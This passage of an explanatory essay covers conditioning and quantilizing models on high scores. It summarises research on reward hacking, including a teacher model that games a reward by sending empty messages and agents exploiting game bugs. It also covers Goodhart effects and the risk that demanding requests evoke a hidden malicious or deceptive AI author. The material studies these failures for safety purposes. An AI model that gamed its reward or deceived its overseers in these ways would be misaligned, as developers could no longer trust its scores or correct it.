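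Choosing a whole plan in advance restores the bound. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 includes the dangerous action as a response to falling behind. A quantilizer that picks from the better half of all plans chooses such a plan at most 0.2 percent of the time. Half of those episodes never fall behind, so at most 0.1 percent of all episodes are dangerous. Carey's theory likewise treats a complete policy as one action. However, a recording shows only what an operator did under one set of chance events, so developers would have to estimate what the same operator would have done under another.

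### High scores and faulty scoring

A very high score can be evidence that the scoring went wrong. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 exploits a bug in a game, and half of those runs score 100. Among runs that don't exploit the bug, only 1 in 10,000 scores 100. In 10,000 runs, then, about six score 100, and five of those exploit the bug. A model that reproduces the data exactly will therefore exploit the bug about 83 percent of the time when given a target score of 100, although 99.9 percent of the recorded runs don't exploit it.

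This doesn't violate the 1/*q* bound. Only about 6 runs in 10,000 meet the target, so the bound allows the share of exploits to rise more than a thousandfold. That share started at 1 in 1,000, so even a rise to 100% would be within the bound.

Exploits make up a smaller share of the runs that meet a less demanding target. If a tenth of honest runs and all of the exploits score at least 60, exploits make up about 1 percent of the runs that meet a target of "60 or more". Better players would also reduce the share. If 1 honest run in 100 scored 100, only about 5 percent of the runs with that score would be exploits. The danger depends on how far the target exceeds what honest runs in the data usually achieve.

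Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same effect without a specific bug. They write the score as the true value *V* plus an error *X*, assume that the two are independent, and keep only cases where the score exceeds a threshold. What happens as the threshold rises depends on how common extreme errors are:

- **Heavy-tailed errors.** Here extreme errors are fairly common. If they are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, a huge score most likely comes from a huge error and ordinary quality. The average true value of the selected cases falls back to the average of all cases, so the selection achieves nothing.
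- **Light-tailed errors.** If extreme errors become rare fast enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected cases rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models for language-model answers. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, one reward model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. An automated search for high-scoring strings raised the score only from about 0.3 to 2.2, using text that the chat model would almost never produce. This is mildly reassuring for text scored by similar reward models. But the proofs assume that errors are independent of quality, which is probably false in practice. A bug in a game or a test program can also create a sudden jump in the score that a few thousand samples would miss.

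Carey's experiments come closest to testing how conditioning behaves under a faulty score. They used three games with human demonstrations. Each "quantilizer" was a network trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, the same examples that conditioning on a high score selects.

| Game | What the score rewards | What the designer wants | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
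| Hopper | Leaning forward | Moving forward without falling | Leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, imitating the top 1 percent of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee.

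These results support the claim that staying near human behaviour avoids some of a maximiser's worst exploits, but they provide little evidence about very demanding targets. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper were tiny, and in Video Pinball a stricter selection did not clearly raise even the score it selected for. The 83 percent figure was calculated, not measured, and there is little direct experimental evidence that large conditioned models reproduce rare exploits when asked for very high scores. *Decision Transformer* raised a related concern in 2021, that malicious reward design could lead a return-conditioned model to behave in unintended ways.

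### Actions that nobody recorded

The bound applies to the model's probabilities, which may differ from those in the recordings. Suppose no demonstrator would ever take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 because it has too little data to rule it out. If the model gives meeting the target a probability of 1 in 1,000, conditioning on the target can raise the chance of that action a thousandfold, to 10 percent. In Carey's framework, a strategy that gives any probability to an action missing from the demonstrations has no lower limit on its true performance.

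Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take. It should be especially slow to rule out simple patterns of behaviour, and a strategy for getting the maximum reward can be simple to describe. In their idealised setting, more data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

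Their experiment used reinforcement learning with a limit on the new policy's KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats. Conditioning on an outcome of probability *q* moves a model by ln(1/*q*) nats, so the two methods can be compared. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to conditioning on an outcome that occurs about once in 22,000 attempts, and 20 nats to one that occurs about once in 485 million.

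The language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student, and only the teacher received further training. The teacher earned a reward when a separate program classified the student's reply as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then did the same. These shorter turns also left room for more rewards in the conversation. The first few empty messages used most of the 20 nats. Later ones used very little, because Mixtral itself predicted that the pattern would continue.

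GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, rated the original model's teaching better than this teacher's 89 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time when the limit was 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the new policy behaved very differently from the people the model had learned from, even though it stayed close to the model.

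The experiment is indirect evidence about conditioning, because the training searched for a high-reward policy, while conditioning only reweights what the model already predicts. But the experiment also showed that the predictor readily continues a simple pattern no person would follow, and this weakness exists before the search begins. A demanding target would also favour that pattern if it were the most likely way to reach the target.

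Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It considers several plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. In theory, with suitable settings, an action that the demonstrator would never take is very likely to get a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version, and the system would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

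### What an unlikely request implies

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) defend the premise that a model can be a predictor without aims of its own. They argue that training has to add very little to a model that already knows a lot about the world to give it the goal of predicting the next word, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated to specify. Training on prediction should therefore be less likely to produce a model that secretly pursues something simpler and only pretends to cooperate. They consider prediction the easiest case they know of for avoiding this kind of deception, but they don't consider the problem solved.

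A pure predictor can be dangerous if it predicts the writing of a dangerous author. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have suggested exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Similarly, a request for work far beyond what people normally produce makes an AI author more likely. If the model assigns some probability to that AI being malicious, it may write what a malicious AI would write.

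The calculation resembles the one for the bug. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to there being a hidden, malicious AI that could produce any text a user might ask for. If the probability that people would produce the requested text is 1 in 100, the hidden AI accounts for about 1 percent of the cases that fit the request. Its share rises to about 99 percent if that probability is 1 in a million.

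Extra conditions can make an AI author less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories but safety researchers have kept working. However, each added condition makes the request less probable, and a sufficiently capable hidden AI could have faked the evidence of the disaster. Training only on older text would lower the probability the model initially assigns to such an AI existing, but it would also discard useful data.

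This concern rests mostly on argument so far. In one example, a version of GPT-3.5 continued an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". This was a single text, and the model's earlier fine-tuning may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI. The 2026 experiments on conditional misalignment, in which a request for Python formatting brought out hostile answers, are stronger evidence that a prompt can evoke traits the user never asked for. But those traits came from fine-tuning on insecure code, and the request was not demanding. Neither result shows that more ambitious requests make a malicious author more likely.

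A forum essay, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, is more optimistic. It proposes extending Korbak and colleagues' pretraining labels to deceit, power-seeking and other unwanted behaviour. The program would block bad labels, and the probability the model gave them before blocking would also serve as a warning. This selects against bad behaviour directly, rather than relying on a high score to exclude it. The essay accepts that the programs assigning the labels make mistakes, and that a superhuman system might invent kinds of bad behaviour that no label covers. It also suggests labelling authors by estimated IQ and perhaps requesting a band of 175 to 180. Hardly any real text would deserve that label, so the request would carry the risks that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

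Accurate predictions can also cause harm when people act on them. If investors trust a model's forecast that a share price will fall, they may sell and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the price would rise might also have come true, and selecting for accuracy alone does not favor the forecast with the better outcome.

Developers usually train chat models further with rewards, and it is unclear whether the result is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that maximising reward, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, has the same ideal solution as updating that model on evidence by Bayes' rule. In the ideal case, the penalised maximiser and the conditioned predictor are the same policy, so calling it a predictor does not make it safer. Real training departs from the ideal, for example by settling on one way of answering when several are equally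 good. It might also produce a model with aims of its own.

Their most practical advice is to ask for less. A developer would try increasingly demanding requests and stop when the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. Decision Transformer suits this method because the user can set an exact return, but a careless user can also ask for a far higher return than the data contain. The method needs a trustworthy measure of improvement. In the game with the bug, scores would keep rising as exploits replaced legitimate play, so a developer who watched only the score would not know when to stop.
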